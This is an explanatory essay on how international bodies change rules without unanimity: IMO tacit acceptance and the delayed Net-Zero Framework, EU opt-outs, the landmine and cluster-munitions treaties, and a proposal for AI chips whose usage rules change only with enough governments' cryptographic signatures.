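IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. For example, the committee adopted an update to the rules on the radio and satellite equipment that ships use to call for help in April 2022, and the update entered into force on 1 January 2024, according to an IMO list of amendments.

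The tonnage test gives extra blocking power to countries with large ship registers. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, so with one or two other large registries they could stop an amendment that nearly every other government accepts. Governments with few maritime experts lose influence, because the deadline for objecting may pass before they have studied the text. A government that objects in time isn't bound by the amendment, even if too few others object to stop it.

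Tacit acceptance starts only after governments have adopted an amendment, and adoption can stall. The Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut shipping's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2050, came up for adoption in October 2025 as an amendment to IMO's pollution treaty. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) recounts that the United States led a group seeking to delay the framework and threatened to retaliate against countries that supported it. Adoption needed a two-thirds majority, but the opponents moved to adjourn for a year, which took only a simple majority, and won.

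By spring 2026, 59 countries supported the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. Supporters had regained a majority, at 54%, but adoption would have taken 74 votes. In later talks, several delegations raised a new objection, arguing that mandatory payments don't belong in that part of the treaty. The session due to vote in December didn't reconvene, and Ship & Bunker (2026), in *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, expected this to push adoption into 2027. On 3 December, Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that governments were about to delay the framework further and reopen some of its main provisions.

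Tacit acceptance suits routine updates to rules that governments already support. An AI agreement could use it to keep a list of required safety tests current, since a test can become outdated within months. It would help much less with the initial decision on whether developers must run any tests.

### Opting out

Members can also keep a veto over their own obligations and give up the veto over everyone else's. The European Union's enhanced cooperation procedure lets nine or more countries adopt a law among themselves if the whole group can't agree within a reasonable time. A plan for a single European patent needed unanimity because it settled which languages patents would use, and Spain and Italy objected to a system based on English, French and German. In 2012 the other 25 members used the procedure to go ahead. Italy joined three years later, while Spain stayed out.

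This worked because 25 countries can share a patent even if another country doesn't. Fishing is different. In 1995 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization set a limit of 27,000 tonnes for Greenland halibut and gave the EU 3,400 tonnes of it. Any member could exempt itself from the limit by objecting, and the EU did so and set its own quota of 18,630 tonnes. If the EU had caught its full quota and the other members their full shares, the total would have been 42,230 tonnes, 56% over the limit. Canada, which fished the same stock, seized a Spanish trawler that March.

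A requirement to test AI hiring software is more like the patent, while a ban on a dangerous kind of AI system is more like the fishing limit.

### Leaving the forum

When a consensus body doesn't allow opt-outs, supporters of a stricter rule can negotiate it in another forum. States have twice gone outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to write a treaty that its members wouldn't all agree to.

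The first was about landmines. In May 1996 the convention's parties tightened the restrictions on anti-personnel mines but didn't ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. They negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 countries signed.

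Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after the convention's parties failed in November 2006 to agree to negotiate a treaty. In May 2008, 107 countries adopted a ban in Dublin.

In both cases, the organisers started with governments that already supported a ban, set a short deadline and made clear that they would not wait for reluctant powers. States that opposed a ban therefore could not veto it. But the United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither treaty, and in July 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine.

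Supporters argue, with some evidence, that a ban also makes a weapon disreputable among countries that haven't joined. In 2014 the United States, still outside the landmine treaty, decided to stop using anti-personnel mines anywhere except Korea. A later administration reversed that policy in 2020, so the effect wasn't very secure. Members can also leave because a major power hasn't joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

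The cluster-munitions treaty later changed bargaining in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum its supporters had bypassed to negotiate it. In 2011 the United States and other military powers proposed a protocol to the Convention that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. It failed after about 50 countries objected, many because it would have made newer weapons look legitimate. Before 2008 they might have accepted such a protocol as better than nothing. Once they had a full ban of their own, they used the consensus rule to block the weaker one, even though it would have covered states outside the full ban. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate outside the Convention, but the same military powers probably wouldn't join.

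### AI chips that need several signatures

All these rules rely on governments to carry out what they have agreed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss building the voting rule into hardware. Each specialised AI chip would come with a second, tamper-resistant processor that checks the chip's activity and can stop it from breaking agreed rules. One rule might forbid training a very large model without certain safety tests. To change the rules, the parties to the agreement would have to sign a software update with their cryptographic keys, and the processor would reject an update with too few signatures.

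This is only a proposal. It would need a design that rival governments all trust, inspectors in the factories, and a way to handle the many powerful chips that don't have the extra processor.

If *n* parties hold keys and an update needs *k* signatures, the blocking minority is *n* − *k* + 1, as in an ordinary vote. (The paper puts the number at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. With five parties and four signatures required, a single refusal still leaves four.) For five parties:

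| Signatures required | Refusals that block new rules | Most parties the others can overrule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

If an update needs signatures from three of five countries (*k* = 3), three countries could adopt a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by the other two. With *k* = 4, four countries could still target the fifth. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto, either by requiring every signature or by getting extra votes. For example, if an update needed seven of ten votes, a country with four votes could block it alone, but a country with three couldn't.

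The basic version requires all the major parties to sign any change. This protects each party from abuse, but it slows the adoption of new restrictions and leaves them only as strict as the most risk-tolerant party will accept.

Each update would also expire, perhaps after three months, so nobody could keep using old rules. If the parties hadn't agreed on a new update by then, all the chips would lock. To prevent this, the basic version lets a majority extend the current rules. With five parties, any one of them can block a change, but it takes three to block an extension.

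The number of signatures needed for an extension affects which parties have more bargaining power. If one is enough, chips keep running under the old rules, and a party that opposes new restrictions loses nothing by refusing to sign them. It could also cheat by signing a strict update in public and secretly extending the old rules for its own data centres. If an extension needs every signature, any party can shut down the industry, and the most cautious one can use that threat to demand more safety. But a party could also use its veto to demand trade concessions, or to disable its rivals' chips after finding a way around the controls on its own.

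Aarne and Petrie give an argument for accepting even this veto. If AI development could endanger all of humanity, it may be right that it continues only while every major party consents. Because the chips stop when governments fail to agree, this veto helps whoever wants more caution, whereas a veto over an ordinary treaty lets companies carry on and so helps whoever wants fewer rules. They think the arrangement would be more feasible if it applied only to chips used for AI research, so that a dispute between governments wouldn't switch off the systems that hospitals and power grids depend on.

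A government that could break the controls might prefer to cheat. In the paper's simple model of two rival blocs, continued cooperation is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing and catastrophe are each worth 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, breaking the agreement first is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *w*, where *w* is the chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. This is better than cooperating only if *w* is above 0.74. The inputs are guesses, and changing them can change the result considerably. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 0.56. Building the rules into chips could also raise *w*, because the other side's chips would stay restricted while it looked for a way to respond.

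The chips could have a set of baseline rules for parties that reject a change. When its update expired, a chip would switch to these rules instead of locking. They would be stricter than the normal rules but would always allow some uses. For example, small groups of chips could run any program, and a model that the parties had once approved as safe could stay in use permanently. An outvoted country could then refuse the new rules and still run its everyday AI services, which would make a system without a veto easier to accept. But the authors think that the baseline would be very hard to build into early versions, and that a major power would probably still refuse any arrangement that could shut it out of frontier AI research indefinitely.
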